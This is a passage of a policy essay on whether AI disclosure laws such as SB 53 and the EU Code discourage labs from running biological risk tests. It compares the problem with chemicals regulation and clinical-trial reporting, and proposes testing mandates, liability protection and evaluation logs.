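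The EU Code partly addresses this by setting standards for evaluation as well as requiring it. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include a copy with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. It also calls for independent external evaluators for each new covered model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

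SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 working days before the model's release, so even a useful outside test can fall short of that recommendation. "Adequate" is also open to interpretation, and the European AI Office will have to decide how much testing is enough.

Heavier fines for hiding results could make matters worse if labs remained free not to test. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. A lab has more reason not to test if it expects investigators to find every bad result.

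### Chemicals and clinical trials

American chemicals law has long combined a duty to disclose with almost no duty to test. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must usually notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any test data it has, but it doesn't have to produce any. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, gives the EPA's estimate that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained data on health or safety.

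The EPA filled the gap with computer models that compared each new chemical with similar ones. It could order companies to run tests, but first had to show that existing data were insufficient and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or its production and exposure were substantial. When the agency's reviews began in 1979, 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and it had since used this power for fewer than 200 of them.

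These figures show that requiring companies to hand over data does little to make them produce it, but not that companies avoided testing because they would have to disclose the results. GAO blamed the time and expense, since tests could take more than a year and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many companies would probably have skipped them even if they could have kept the results secret.

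The EPA also began a program in 1998 that asked companies to volunteer data on chemicals made or imported in large quantities. Companies provided data on about 2,800 chemicals, but the industry did not agree to provide testing for 300 of those on the original list. Two years after its first report, GAO called the agency's voluntary programs noteworthy but found that data collection had been slow in some cases.

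Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to decide how risky every new chemical is. It previously did so for about 20% of them, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* explains that a company can't start production until the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. The law still sets no minimum amount of data, but a company with no evidence now runs a greater risk of being kept from producing its chemical.

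Clinical trials present nearly the opposite problem. A drug company generally needs trials to win approval, so a disclosure duty is unlikely to make it skip them, but it can still fail to report the results. Sponsors of most later-stage trials must send their results to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing. In 2026, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this rule had no results there. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

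That suggests compliance of about 70%, although King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not say what period it examined. Compliance falls short even though the FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million.

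The trial rule exempts the earliest human studies of a drug and feasibility studies of devices. An AI law could similarly exempt exploratory tests during training and require results only from a fixed set of tests on the finished model. Researchers could then experiment without preparing a public report each time. But a lab might label a test "exploratory" after seeing an alarming result, so it would have to declare the purpose of each test beforehand.

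Medical devices provide some evidence of how firms respond when they can no longer keep bad news private. In 2019, the FDA ended a reporting exemption and released 6 million previously withheld reports of device problems. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from firms learning about their competitors' products, and less from losing their own secrecy. This is mildly reassuring about the incentive in the worked example, but Kao and Cunningham measured innovation rather than testing.

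### Rules that would keep labs testing

A minimum testing rule is the most direct remedy. It could require every large developer to run a knowledge benchmark, a long task with tools and an expert red-teaming exercise on a copy of the model without safeguards. To measure uplift, developers could rely on the regular shared trial proposed in the essay METR published.

Regulators rarely know enough to list every useful test, and a company can stop testing when it reaches the end of the list. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from consumer products. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. Outside evaluators who are free to add their own tests would make it harder for a company to do only what is on the list.

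A legislature could instead discourage labs from skipping tests by treating untested models as high-risk. In the worked example, an untested model would then earn the lab 40, so the lab would test to get 65. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar when they put a model in the lower class because they can't rule out that it belongs there. Applying this approach to the upper class would be harsh, because labs have no agreed way to prove that a model falls short of it. The law would have to specify what evidence was enough.

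A lab might also avoid testing for fear of liability. If its model contributed to an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask what the lab had known, and a lab that had never run the test could plead ignorance. SecureBio proposes liability protection for developers that accept independent testing and act on the results, and argues that this would give them a reason to look for biological risks before deployment. In the worked example, protection worth more than 5 to the lab would make testing worthwhile even with compulsory disclosure.

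Broad protection from liability would leave victims to cover their own losses and give labs less reason to be careful. A narrower rule could protect testing by preventing lawyers from using the mere existence of a worrying result as proof of fault. A lab would remain fully liable if it ignored that result, and the rule would not protect a decision to release a dangerous model.

Liability does not make disclosure rules unnecessary here, because an engineered pandemic could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary and mandatory disclosure work equally well if firms must pay for all harm regardless of how careful they were, but their reasoning depends on buyers expecting full compensation and therefore not needing to worry about the risk.

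Whistleblower protection helps the state discover results that a lab has hidden. SB 53's special protections cover California-based staff who work on catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen add that every California-based employee is protected when reporting a violation of the act to the government. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. In the EU, staff with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026. A tester employed in Texas or London might have neither SB 53's protection nor the EU's.

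Whistleblower protections help much less when nobody ran the test. A lab breaks no rule by skipping a study that its framework never promised, and without the study, an employee who suspects a danger has little evidence to report. A manager who fears leaks might even prefer that staff never learn of the danger. Whistleblower protection therefore works better as a supplement to a testing duty than as a substitute for one.

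### How to detect missing tests

Published reports can't show which tests a lab decided against. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation logs held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. These logs would have to list each biological test when the lab planned it, and give the reason for any cancellation, to reveal missing tests. A simple count of tests would be misleading because labs also retire tests for good reasons, as Anthropic plans to do with its DNA-screening task.

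A change in the law would provide the best comparison. If California lowered its computation threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, many models would come under the duty to publish for the first time. Suppose labs canceled one in ten planned uplift studies on these models before the change and four in ten after it, while the rate for models that were already covered stayed the same. That would be strong evidence that the duty discouraged testing. The logs would have to start well before the change to provide a baseline.

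Researchers could learn something sooner by asking testers, in confidence, whether their team had dropped, narrowed or postponed a biological test because it might have to publish the result. Internal messages that emerge from an investigation such as Bonta's could also show this. One clear message would prove that it happens, though not how often. If testers said that mainly uplift studies were affected, legislators could require those and let labs decide which benchmarks to run.
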